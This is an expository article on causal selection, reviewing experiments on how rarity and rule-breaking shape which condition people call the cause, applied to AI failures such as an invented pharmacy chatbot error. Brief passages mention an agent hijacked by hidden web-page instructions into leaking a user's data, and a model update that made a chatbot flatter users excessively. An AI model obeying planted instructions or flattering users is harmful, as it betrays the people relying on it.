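# Statistical and prescriptive norms in judging which condition of an AI failure was abnormal

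## How one condition comes to be called the cause of an AI failure

Causal selection is picking out one or a few of the many conditions behind an event as "the cause" and treating the rest as background. A condition here is any factor without which the event would not have happened as it did. After a forest fire, people name the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Psychologists and philosophers have found that people tend to name the condition that was abnormal. A condition can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule, and the two do not always go together. This matters for AI failures because a harmful answer from a chatbot usually depends on several conditions, and different people control them.

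### What a chatbot's reply depends on

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model's weights are numbers, set by training, that it uses to compute the probability of each possible next token. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user writes. The user's input is the question, along with anything the user said earlier or attached. Token sampling is the random choice of the next token according to the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Deployment covers the code that assembles the model's input, the tools and databases the model can use, and the people it serves.

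Settings such as temperature have a default, which is the value used if nobody changes the setting. The default is not necessarily the most common value or the one the developer recommends.

A failure can involve all of these at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an agent (a system that acts through tools as well as answering questions) that sends a user's private data to a stranger. A description of the incident could mention the web page whose hidden instructions hijacked the agent, or the developer's code that failed to filter them out. Both descriptions would be correct, but they concern different parties who could have prevented the leak.

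### The but-for test and its long list

Lawyers normally use the but-for test to decide whether a factor was among the causes of a harm. A factor passes if the harm would not have occurred without it, with the rest of the situation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The test relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

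Too many conditions pass the test of whether the outcome would have happened without them. A fire would not have started without the spark, but it also needed oxygen and dry wood. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee give the example of sending an email, which depended on its author pressing "send" but also on the electricity supply, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion from the room. A chatbot's wrong answer likewise depends on the weights, the system prompt and the user's wording, but also on the power supply and the founding of the company.

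Because token sampling is random, a model might give the wrong answer in three runs out of ten with an old system prompt and in nine out of ten with a new one. When it gives a wrong answer with the new prompt, nobody can say that the answer would have been right without it. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this problem with a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Someone turns up a dial that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off, but it might have gone off anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis amended his rule so that one event causally depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. Under that rule, the wrong answer causally depends on the new prompt.

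With software, an investigator can sometimes run the test instead of imagining it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots that removes a suspect message from the record, reruns the episode and checks whether the harm recurs. The rerun is exact only if the model's weights are the same, the serving software is deterministic and the environment uses the same random seeds. With a hosted commercial model, the investigator has to rerun the episode many times and estimate how much removing the message reduced the risk.

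The but-for test can also identify too few causes, depending on how the factors combine. In a conjunctive structure the outcome needs all of them, as a fire needs spark and fuel, while in a disjunctive structure any one is enough. Suppose a chatbot's system prompt and a document it consults contain the same wrong figure, and either would have produced the wrong answer. Removing one changes nothing, so neither passes the test, although between them they plainly produced the error. Courts reject that result and hold two culpable people liable when each did enough to cause the harm alone.

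Du and Chen's system grades each factor by dividing one by the number of factors that an analyst must change, or deliberately hold fixed, to avert the outcome. If either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome, the analyst must change both, so each gets a grade of one half. If the outcome needs both factors, changing either one averts it, so each gets a grade of one. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, so the grade gives no reason to pick the spark over the oxygen as the cause.

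Real conjunctive AI failures are easy to find but hard to confirm. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users excessively. In an explanation cited by Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem.

### Whether picking one condition matters

For a long time, most philosophers who noticed causal selection, the practice of singling out one condition as the cause, thought it unworthy of study. John Stuart Mill's *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), describes a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but his death also required his constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the weather. Mill held that the real cause was the whole set of conditions. He thought people single out the dish because eating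 it was an event, and the last condition to arrive, while the others were standing states. But people do not always follow that rule. They also say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, and Mill took such examples as proof of the "capricious manner in which we select" a cause.

In his 1973 paper "Causation", Lewis wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination", meaning the principles by which people single out one cause as "the" cause. He asked only what it is to be one of the causes. The philosopher Ned Hall held in 2004 that a complete list of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood along with the lightning.

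In light of later experiments, these dismissals by Mill and Lewis contain much of the answer. Mill's sentinel had a duty to be at his post. Lewis's list of the sorts of cause that people single out includes abnormal or extraordinary ones and those we deem good or bad. These correspond roughly to rarity and rule-breaking, though Lewis mentioned them only to set them aside.

Egalitarianism, as Bebb and Beebee call it, is the view that our ordinary concept of causation treats all these conditions alike. There is a serious argument for it. Suppose a neighbour promises to water a plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either the neighbour or the Queen had watered it, but people call only the neighbour's omission a cause. If the Queen had made the promise instead, they would presumably call only her omission a cause, even if she and the neighbour had both spent the day exactly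 as they did. If causation is a relation in the world that doesn't depend on human interests, it is odd for a promise to settle which omission killed the plant. A neutral concept is also useful in practice. For example, a court may want to establish what harm a defendant's negligence did before deciding whether the defendant is culpable.

The egalitarian still has to explain why people pick the condition they do. Bebb and Beebee see two possible explanations. Either the psychological mechanism behind the choice is defective and produces false judgments, or people correctly judge that all the conditions are causes but mention only the one relevant to the conversation. They add that the usual questionnaires, which ask people how strongly they agree that one thing caused another, are poorly suited to testing the conversational explanation.

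The best-known reply came from Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*. They accept egalitarianism for what they call causal structure, the full pattern of what depends on what. Someone who knows that pattern can already predict what would happen under any change to the situation, so a separate concept of "the actual cause" that included every condition would add nothing. In their example, a student who fails a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the second deserves her attention. On this account, the concept of actual cause is useful because it selects only some of the conditions, and those tend to be worth changing.

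The philosopher James Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* separates the question of whether something was among the causes from the question of which cause stands out. This seems the most defensible position. On Woodward's account, Lewis was wrong to treat selection as unsystematic, because experiments show regular patterns in it. These patterns do not imply that every causal judgment is selective. A person can judge whether something was among the causes without any reference to what is normal. For example, whether a poison killed a particular person does not depend on how often people swallow that poison. The regularity of people's choices is therefore a reason to study them, but it does not show that the spark contributed more to the fire than the oxygen did.

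Woodward also has a reservation about the oxygen example. Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick found in 1991 that people think a factor that is always present is not a cause at all, rather than a less important cause than the spark. Woodward therefore prefers the example of dry leaves, which are common in a forest but not always present. A model's weights are more like the oxygen than the leaves, because they are the same in every conversation until the developer replaces them.

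### Statistical and prescriptive norms

Something is abnormal only relative to a norm, and Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish two kinds. A statistical norm is a fact about what usually happens. A day much colder than usual for the season violates one, though no one has done anything wrong. A prescriptive norm concerns what ought to happen. Interrupting a speaker may violate one even in a department where everybody interrupts.

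Prescriptive norms can be moral, or they can come from laws or institutional policies. In a much-repeated experiment, a professor broke an office rule by taking a pen, while an assistant was allowed to take one. People named the professor, not the assistant, as the cause of the resulting shortage. Other prescriptive norms are norms of proper functioning, which define what a part of a designed system or an organism is supposed to do. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a smoke-filled room violates a norm of this kind, but not a moral norm.

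A default is not necessarily a statistical or prescriptive norm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, separates hard rules that no developer or user can override from a larger set of defaults that they may change. A developer who changes one of those defaults has departed from a starting value without breaking a rule.

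In daily life, statistical and prescriptive norms mostly coincide because people mostly follow rules. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that each is a rough guide to the other, since we expect people to do what is best and assume that what many people do cannot be very bad. We therefore need a case where the two conflict to tell which kind affects a causal judgment.

### A pharmacy's assistant

In an invented case, a pharmacy's chatbot answers customers' questions about their medicines, and it tells one customer to take twice the right dose. An engineer had edited the system prompt without the review that company policy requires, as engineers there often do. The customer had phrased the question in a way that is rare but that no rule forbids. The temperature was at its default. With only the unreviewed edit or only the rare phrasing, the chatbot would have given the right dose.

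The structure is conjunctive, meaning that the failure required both the edit and the phrasing. Each therefore passes the but-for test, and Du and Chen's formula would give each the full grade of one. The weights are also a condition of the failure. Singling out one condition as the cause requires a further criterion, and if that criterion is abnormality, the result depends on whether the norm is statistical or prescriptive.

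| Condition | Statistical norm | Prescriptive norm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt without review | Conforms: engineers there often skip the review | Violates: company policy requires the review |
| Customer's unusual phrasing | Violates: few customers write this way | Conforms: no rule forbids it |
| Temperature at its default | Conforms: nobody had changed it | Conforms: no rule forbids it |

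The phrasing was abnormal by the statistical norm, which makes an odd question the cause of the overdose advice, whereas the edit was abnormal by the prescriptive norm, which makes the cause an engineer who skipped a review. The temperature was normal by both norms, so it is treated as a background condition. The advice itself violated a norm of proper functioning, since the assistant exists to give correct doses, but it is not a candidate cause because it is the outcome to be explained.

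Each condition in the story is abnormal in one sense and normal in the other, but small changes would remove this conflict. If engineers at the company almost always obtained the review, the unreviewed edit would be rare as well as forbidden, which would make it a much stronger candidate for the cause. If half the customers phrased their questions in this way, the phrasing would no longer be abnormal in either sense.

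Hitchcock and Knobe hold that people combine statistical and prescriptive norms into one overall degree of normality and compare candidate causes on that scale. But they do not say how much weight each kind of norm gets, so their theory does not predict whether a common breach of the rules will seem more or less normal than a rare but permitted phrasing.

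## Experiments on rule-breaking and on rarity

An experiment has to hold frequency constant to isolate the effect of a broken rule. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser did this in 2008 with the professor's pen vignette, a very short story for participants to judge. It is set in an office where everyone takes pens but only some people are allowed to.

### The professor and the pens

The receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups usually take the pens, and the receptionist keeps emailing the faculty to remind them of the rule. One Monday morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

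According to *Cause and Norm*, each participant rated one of two sentences, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, participants on the whole denied that the assistant had caused the problem, although the receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one. Hitchcock and Knobe infer that candidate causes compete in people's minds even when the question mentions only one of them.

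Professors and assistants differ in status as well as in what the rule allows them, and readers may resent a professor who helps himself to free pens. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (2015), Phillips, Luguri and Knobe avoided this problem by comparing judgments of Professor Smith in two versions of the story. Some of their 399 participants read the original. The others read a version in which both groups may take the pens, both usually do, and the receptionist's emails remind everyone that they may. In both versions, professors usually take pens, and Professor Smith does the same thing with the same result. Agreement that he caused the problem averaged 4.82 in the original and 2.39 in the second version. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

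*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) describes another variant, by Roxborough and Cumby, in which professors always took pens and assistants never did. Participants still tended to name the professor.

Phillips and colleagues suspected that the ratings arise because a broken rule makes people treat the lawful alternative, in which the professor takes no pen, as worth considering. To test this, they had participants read a conversation in which one person raises this possibility and another dismisses it as irrelevant, then rate how far they agreed with the dismissal. Participants found the possibility more relevant when the professor had broken the rule (5.08 against 3.42, again out of 7). This result fits the theory, but it fits equally well if people first decide that the professor caused the problem and then find it relevant to imagine him acting otherwise.

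A follow-up therefore dropped the rule, and all 234 participants read the version in which professors are allowed to take pens. Some summarised the story, while others wrote about what else the professor could have decided to do. The second group rated the professor as more of a cause (3.04 against 2.34). Thinking about alternatives thus raised the rating even without rule-breaking, but by less than a third as much as the rule had, and the rating stayed well below the midpoint. Writing a paragraph may be a weak way to make an alternative seem relevant, as the researchers expected, or the rule may also affect ratings in some other way.

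### Broken rules with nobody to blame

Saying "Professor Smith caused the problem" could be a polite way of blaming him, so Hitchcock and Knobe wanted cases in which something violates a norm but blame makes no sense. They tested two such cases on 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or held doctorates in philosophy. As before, each participant rated one statement per story on a 7-point scale.

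In the drug vignette, a hospital intern wants to give a patient a new drug for a kidney problem. The pharmacist must sign to confirm that the drug is in stock, and the attending doctor must sign to confirm that it suits the patient. The pharmacist checks the stock and signs. The doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids its use for kidney problems, but signs anyway. The patient recovers at once, with no ill effects. Agreement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery averaged 3.9, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist's. Nobody can be blamed for a recovery, so the wish to blame someone does not straightforwardly explain the difference.

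The machine vignette has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, but not if only one does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both touch it. Participants gave the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers ranked the candidates in the same order in both stories, which makes it less likely that people were simply confusing causation with something else. (*Cause and Norm* prints identical averages for the philosophers in the two stories, 5.3 and 3.5, alongside quite different test statistics, so one pair is probably a misprint.)

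Both vignettes weaken the blame explanation, though researchers still argue about it. They are weaker tests of rule-breaking than the pen vignette, which is the only one of the three to state that the forbidden act was as common as the permitted one. The machine vignette doesn't specify how often the red wire touches the battery, and readers will naturally assume that this is rare because the wire isn't supposed to be there. The drug vignette has a similar problem, since Hitchcock and Knobe themselves assume that attending doctors will not normally approve such requests. The two jobs in it also differ, since the doctor decides whether the treatment is right and the pharmacist only whether there is enough of the drug.

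The effect of a rule is clearest when people fail to act. In a story that Knobe published in 2005, a factory rule makes Lauren responsible for oiling the machines, while Jane is not supposed to do it. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. It would have kept running if either woman had oiled it. Thirty-five people rated each statement on a scale from 0 to 6. Agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown averaged 3.34, while agreement that Jane caused it averaged 0.37. Neither woman oiled the machine, so the difference in ratings came almost entirely from whose job it was.

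### Moral rules, policies and proper functioning

The rules in these stories include all three kinds of prescriptive norm: moral, institutional and proper functioning. As Hitchcock and Knobe note, an act that a policy forbids, such as taking a pen, is often not wrong in itself, although a fair and useful policy may create a moral duty to follow it. The red wire's position violates a norm of proper functioning, but it would be odd to call it bad in any deeper sense.

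The boundary between moral norms and norms of proper functioning is loose. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a company whose rich and corrupt owners make dolls that few families can afford. An employee who ignores the production rules there may do nothing immoral, since no innocent person suffers much from the inefficiency. The rules still keep the factory running, so they resemble a machine's design more than a moral code. Lauren's duty to oil the machines can be read the same way. If Jane took over the oiling, she might neglect her own task, or the two women would have to keep checking with each other. Making Lauren do her job restores the arrangement everybody else relies on.

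Each kind covers different conditions of an AI failure:

| Kind of prescriptive norm | Case from the experiments | Condition of an AI failure that it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | A doctor who lets a patient die out of contempt | A user who tricks a chatbot into helping to harass someone |
| Law or institutional policy | The professor's pen; the doctor's signature | An engineer's edit to the system prompt without the required review |
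| Proper functioning | The red wire | A content filter that passes what it exists to block, or a search tool that returns an outdated dosage table |

The last row matters for software because many of the conditions behind a software failure are components. If the machine vignette is a guide, people will readily call a faulty filter the cause of a failure without blaming it morally. Some conditions belong in more than one row. At the pharmacy whose chatbot recommended a double dose, the review rule was company policy, but if its purpose was to protect patients, an engineer who skipped the review may also have done something morally wrong.

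### Moral disagreement becomes causal disagreement

If a broken rule affects causal judgments, people who disagree about the rule should disagree about the cause. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found this pattern in 2008 with abortion and euthanasia. Icard and Knobe report that people with opposing moral views on these subjects also made opposing judgments about the causal role of those who performed the acts. The finding is a correlation, and opponents and supporters of abortion differ in many other ways, so it cannot show by itself that the moral view came first.

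Another vignette from the 2008 work avoids this problem by varying the morality of the act within the story. Its first row in the table above is the contemptuous doctor. An unconscious homeless man arrives at a hospital with failing organs. On a respirator he could live a week or two but would never wake up. In both versions, Dr Bennett disconnects the machine and the man dies. In one, Bennett thinks the man deserves to die with dignity, and in the other he thinks that a "bum" is wasting his time. Phillips and colleagues reran this experiment with 399 people, who rated the act from 1 (the doctor allowed the man's life to end) to 7 (he ended it). The average was 3.01 for the respectful doctor and 4.54 for the contemptuous one. Asking whether the doctor ended the man's life or allowed it to end is close, but not identical, to asking whether he caused the death.

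Disputes about AI systems would probably follow the same pattern, though these experiments did not test any. Suppose a chatbot gives an adult frank information about a recreational drug, and the adult takes too much. Two people who agree on every event in the logs could still disagree about the cause. One who thinks the developer should have blocked such answers can identify the developer as a rule-breaker, while one who thinks adults are entitled to the information will look elsewhere for the cause.

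### What people undo after a rare event

The best-known early study of rarity, Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), examined "if only" thoughts rather than judgments about causes. Students in British Columbia read about Mr Jones, a banker who dies on his way home from work. He brakes hard for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes and he sets off, a drugged teenager driving a truck at top speed hits his car. In one version, Jones had left work at the usual time but taken the shore road for the view. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early to do some chores. The students completed the sentence that his family kept starting, "If only...".

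Sixty-two students read the version with the unusual route. In their first answers, 33 changed the route and 2 changed the time of departure. Among the 61 who read the version with the early departure, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route. People tended to undo whatever was out of the ordinary for Jones. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to skiing, where changing an exception to the norm is like sliding downhill and changing the norm to an exception is like the harder climb up.

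Improbability alone did not lead people to imagine an event happening differently. The least likely thing in the story was that two vehicles reached the same spot at the same instant, yet nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had arrived two or three seconds sooner. One arrival time is as arbitrary as another, and people do not undo an accident by swapping one arbitrary value for another. Token sampling in a language model looks similar. A particular random draw may have been necessary for a bad answer and very improbable in advance, but another draw would have been no more normal. If the analogy holds, people will rarely blame the answer on the draw.

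The study also shows that what people change when they imagine an alternative can differ from what they would call the cause. Kahneman and Tversky remark that the drugged driver was the natural candidate for the cause, but most students, who had been thinking about Jones's family, altered something about Jones instead. What people wish undone depends on whose perspective they take, as well as on what was unusual. In a further version, students learned that the boy, Tom, had grabbed the car keys from a table after a quarrel with his father. Of those speaking for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the keys out of his reach, compared with 28% of those speaking for Jones's relatives.

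### When one factor's abnormality weakens another

A factor that is rare or breaks a rule can also change how people judge another factor that is normal. In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case of 1870, a man had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the two women had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary people reason the same way. In this effect, which researchers now usually call supersession, one factor's abnormality lowers the causal rating of another.

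In one experiment, Billy and Suzy each log in to a central computer at nine o'clock, and the two logins together delete some emails. Suzy's causal rating averaged 4.12 when Billy had permission to log in and 2.13 when he did not. When the deleted emails contained dangerous viruses, so that the result was welcome, Billy's lack of permission still lowered her rating, from 4.27 to 2.90. Readers had no need to clear Suzy of blame for a good outcome, and might even have been expected to give her more credit for following the rules, but they rated her as less of a cause when Billy broke them.

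Kominsky and colleagues explain the drop in terms of sufficiency, meaning whether a factor is enough to bring about the outcome. Suppose a motion detector goes off only if two people enter a room together. Suzy is supposed to come at nine and Billy is not, but both come and the detector goes off. Because Billy broke a rule, readers imagine what would have happened if he had stayed away. Suzy would have walked in alone, and the detector would not have gone off. Her arrival was enough to set it off only because Billy broke the rule, so it seems a weaker cause. If Billy had been allowed to come, readers would have had little reason to imagine him absent, and her arrival would have seemed enough.

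This explanation predicts that Billy's breach should not affect Suzy's rating in disjunctive cases, where either factor is enough alone. If one person can trip the detector, Suzy trips it whether or not Billy comes. A rival idea is that there is a fixed amount of causation to share, so Billy's larger share leaves less for Suzy. This predicts that her rating will drop whether the detector needs one person or two.

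The researchers first tested the prediction with the detector, asking participants to rate how much Suzy caused it to go off. They then used a game in which no one breaks a rule. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice in the same turn, getting heads and a total of 12. In some versions Alex needed a total above 2, which has a 35 in 36 chance, and in others a total above 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. Participants rated to what extent Alex won because of the coin flip.

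| Factor rated | State of the other factor | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's arrival | Billy was supposed to come | 4.11 | 4.62 |
| Suzy's arrival | Billy was not supposed to come | 2.46 | 4.53 |
| Coin flip | The dice were very likely to succeed | 5.19 | 4.27 |
| Coin flip | The dice were very unlikely to succeed | 2.88 | 4.46 |

The ratings fell sharply where both factors were necessary and hardly moved where either was enough, which counts against the idea that they fall by a fixed amount. Rarity and rule-breaking produced the same pattern, and *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) uses that similarity as a reason to put both into a single formula.

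The evidence from this game about rarity is indirect, though, because participants rated the coin but not the dice. An unlikely roll made the coin seem less of a cause, but the game did not test whether the roll itself seemed more of one.

In the pharmacy case, supersession would mean that people see the customer as less of a cause once they learn that the engineer skipped a review, even though the customer's wording is unchanged and just as necessary. If either the edit or the wording could have produced the wrong dose alone, the engineer's breach should not change how people judge the customer. A company that leaves the skipped review out of its incident report may therefore make its customer look like more of a cause, even if everything it says about the customer is true.

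### Do people pick the rare factor itself?

Experiments in which people choose between a usual and an unusual factor provide more direct evidence. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), Ozdemir and Walker showed participants a box that plays music when stars placed on it spin. In earlier trials, one star had always spun and another had spun only half the time. When both had to spin for the music to play, and both did, the unreliable star's spinning was the less expected factor. In other trials, the music failed to play because stars stayed still. Across the two kinds of trial, 78% of adults chose the less expected factor when the outcome needed both, and 79% chose the more expected one when either was enough. In a second experiment, where one star had spun three times in four and the other one time in four, 67% of adults chose the less expected factor when both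 were needed, which was not reliably better than chance.

Children aged five to seven answered differently. In the first experiment, 31 of 32 chose the more expected factor whichever structure they saw, and in the second, 30 of 32 did. Yet in an earlier study by Samland and colleagues, which changed the pen story to one about a hedgehog who is not allowed to take pens and a bear who is, five-year-olds blamed the shortage on the hedgehog. Sensitivity to broken rules may develop earlier than sensitivity to rarity, which would count against the view that both contribute to a single sense of what is normal. But the hedgehog story makes it easy for children to simply match a bad event with a bad animal. And in a third experiment, which used billiard balls so that the mechanism was visible, children chose the less expected factor more often than they had with the music box.

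Most of these studies ask people about past events. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021), Henne, O'Neill and colleagues asked about a future event. Participants watched short videos in which two balls collide and one rolls towards a goal through a forked tube, while a paddle either moves to block part of the tube or stays still. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal. Participants then completed the sentence "________ will cause the ball to reach the goal" from a menu that included the collision, the paddle and the shape of the tube.

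In the first three experiments, the instructions stated a rule, for example that the balls were not supposed to collide. Participants chose an event more often when it broke a rule than when the same event broke none. The size of this effect varied between videos, and the third experiment showed that part of the variation came from timing, because people also favoured whichever event came last. Mill's guess that people name the last condition to arrive as the cause was therefore partly right, since timing influenced their choices alongside the rule.

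The fourth experiment tested rarity instead of a rule. Each of the 211 participants first watched five videos. In one group's videos, the balls never collided and the paddle never moved, while in the other group's, the balls always collided and the paddle always moved to block the tube. Everyone then saw a video in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. Participants more often selected the event that was unusual in their series, which was the collision for the first group and the motionless paddle for the second. For some participants, the researchers also drew faces on the balls and said that people controlled them. This made the collision seem more intentional, but the researchers found no reliable change in which event participants chose.

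Henne and colleagues count their finding against explanations based on blame, because the ball had not yet reached the goal and there was no bad result for anyone to answer for. But when they controlled for how responsible participants thought the ball would be, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. They concede that judgments of responsibility might influence the choice of cause or follow from it.

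The fourth experiment remains the more direct test of rarity, since participants could choose the rare event itself. It was also an easy case, because the five videos were the participants' main evidence of what these balls and this paddle usually did. They therefore had no other set of cases to compare with, in which the same event would have been common.

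## Rare compared with what

Outside a laboratory, an event usually belongs to many sets of cases, and it can be common in one and rare in another. The reference class is the set someone uses to judge how common the event is, and "statistically abnormal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies that class. Driving home along the shore road was unusual for Mr Jones, but half his neighbours may have gone home that way every evening.

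A theory that people pick out the rare condition has to specify which class of cases they compare it with. The early experiments on rarity and rules did not settle this, and later ones found that the choice of class changes the result.

### Setting rarity against a rule

Knobe and Fraser wrote the pen vignette in reply to the philosopher Julia Driver, who had suggested that people might pick out a rule-breaker because breaking rules is unusual. Both acts in their story were usual, so their experiment could not test whether rarity has an effect of its own.

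In Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby's 2009 variant, professors usually take pens and assistants usually do not. Roxborough reports in *Putting the Folk Back in Folk Psychology* (2016) that students at York University in Toronto rated each character as a cause of the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. They still rated the professor, who broke the rule, as more of a cause, with an average of 0.9 compared with −0.98 for the assistant.

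Roxborough and Cumby expected the assistant's rating to rise once it was unusual for assistants to take pens. It barely moved from the −1.2 that Knobe and Fraser had found among students in North Carolina, but the professor's rating was lower than the 2.2 in that earlier study. Roxborough and Cumby concluded that rarity does matter, though not in the way they had predicted. For a time, the main participants in the debate agreed that both statistical and prescriptive norms affect causal judgments.

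In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) distrusted this result. Roxborough and Cumby had turned to the professor's rating only after their planned comparison showed no difference, which made a chance finding more likely. The result also came from comparing students in one country with students in another, and one of the two studies had only 18 participants.

Another reason for doubt is that Hitchcock and Knobe report the professor's average in the original study as 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. That corresponds to 1.2 on this scale, not 2.2, so one of the two figures must be wrong. If 1.2 is correct, the professor's rating fell by only 0.3, which leaves little to explain.

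### What one person does and what everyone does

Sytsma and colleagues also noticed that participants in the debate had conflated two kinds of statistical norm. A population-level norm is what people in a group generally do in a given situation, and an agent-level norm is what a particular person generally does in it. In their example, 90% of the philosophy professors at an imaginary university almost never smoke during breaks in their seminars, and the other 10% almost always do. Professor Madeline Madeup is one of the smokers. When she smokes during a break, her act is atypical for the university's philosophers but typical for her.

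Even this distinction leaves open which population to use, because Madeup belongs to more than one group. Among the university's smokers, her cigarette is typical at the population level too. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the facts of the case do not determine which class is right.

Sytsma and colleagues expected the two kinds of norm to have different effects. They hold that people who say that someone caused a bad outcome usually mean something close to saying that the person is responsible for it. They predicted that other people's habits would make no difference, because they doubted that people accept "everybody was doing it" as an excuse, even though it may explain why someone acted. They also predicted, contrary to the usual idea about rarity, that a person's own habit would raise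 the causal rating. In their example, if a habitual jaywalker and an occasional one each cause an accident, the habitual one seems more to blame, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. They limited this second prediction to people who could reasonably be expected to know that harm might result.

Six studies based on the pen vignette tested both predictions. The participants were adult native English speakers, recruited online, with little or no training in philosophy.

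| Study | What the story described | Participants | Effect on causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What each group usually does, with the rule about pens | 151 | No significant effect |
| 2 | What each group usually does, without the rule | 183 | No significant effect |
| 3 | What each person usually does, with the rule | 216 | Higher for the habitual pen-taker |
| 4 | What each person usually does, without the rule | 167 | Higher for the habitual pen-taker |
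| 5 | As in study 3, in a rewritten story | 198 | Higher for the habitual pen-taker |
| 6 | What each group and each person usually does | 760 | Higher for the habitual pen-taker; no effect of the group's habits |

In one version of study 3, John, an assistant who is allowed to take pens, takes one almost every time he passes the desk. Professor Smith is not allowed to take pens and almost never does. One Monday both take a pen, and later there are none left. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that John caused the problem averaged 4.81, compared with 2.85 for the professor, even though the professor had broken a rule and done something rare for him.

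Habit may have raised the ratings simply because pens run out, and somebody who takes one at every opportunity has probably taken more of them. In the original story, the pens disappear in the morning and the receptionist needs one later that day, so readers might also assume that John had come back for more. Sytsma and colleagues removed this delay in study 5, and habit still raised the ratings. This result makes the explanation less likely, but a story about a supply that people use up is still unusually likely to show an effect of habit.

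The effect may not extend far beyond such settings. In another story, a company's mainframe crashes if two people log in at the same time. Neither the user's own habits nor those of other users detectably affected readers' judgments. *Following the FAD* (2017), by the same three philosophers, proposes that theories of causation drop typicality and keep only prescriptive norms, which it calls injunctive norms. Habit's lack of effect is consistent with their second prediction if readers assume that the users had no reason to expect a crash, but it means the prediction covers fewer cases than the pen studies alone suggest.

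Sytsma (2019), in *Structure and Norms*, replicated the pen cases and found the same pattern. The replication used eight versions in which the assistant did nothing abnormal. It also corrected a loose phrase in the 2012 stories by describing the professor as "allowed" to take pens, rather than "able" to, when no rule prohibited it.

Another group of participants later rated how responsible the characters were for the problem, instead of how much they caused it. With both sets of ratings combined, about 330 people had read the population-level stories, and about as many had read the agent-level ones. Among readers of the population-level stories, the habits of other professors accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings of Professor Smith, and the rule accounted for about 17%. Among readers of the agent-level stories, his own habits accounted for about 10% and the rule for about 5%.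 Any effect of other professors' habits in these stories must be very small, although a null result cannot prove that there is none.

### Where rarity does raise the rating

Other experiments with human agents have found the opposite effect of habit. Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, showed participants animated videos of a town with two central parking spaces, one of which a delivery truck needs on Fridays. Tom parks in the centre every day from Monday to Friday. In one version Ben does too, and in another he parks there only on Friday. On Friday both spaces are full, so the truck cannot deliver. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far each man caused this.

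When a sign in the square warned that a truck might need a space on Fridays, participants rated Ben, who parked there only occasionally, higher than Tom (6.07 against 4.86). The sign did not forbid parking, so neither man had broken a rule. Without the sign, the two men's ratings did not differ reliably.

Ben rarely parked on Friday, so he broke an agent-level norm by parking then, and this raised his rating. In the pen studies, breaking an agent-level norm lowered the rating. The two stories differ in what readers can infer from a habit. Somebody who keeps taking pens seems careless about a supply that others need. Readers can infer from Tom's habit that one space will be full on Friday whatever Ben does. If Ben knows this and has read the sign, he can foresee that parking in the second space will block the truck. However, Kirfel and Lagnado did not specify whether either man knew the other's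 habits, so participants may not have reasoned this way.

In a second experiment with 735 people, the truck could arrive on any day, on average once every nine days or once every four weeks. How often Ben parked there no longer detectably affected the ratings, even when a sign warned of the truck. Kirfel and Lagnado suggest that people may need to see the outcome as foreseeable before they care how often someone has acted.

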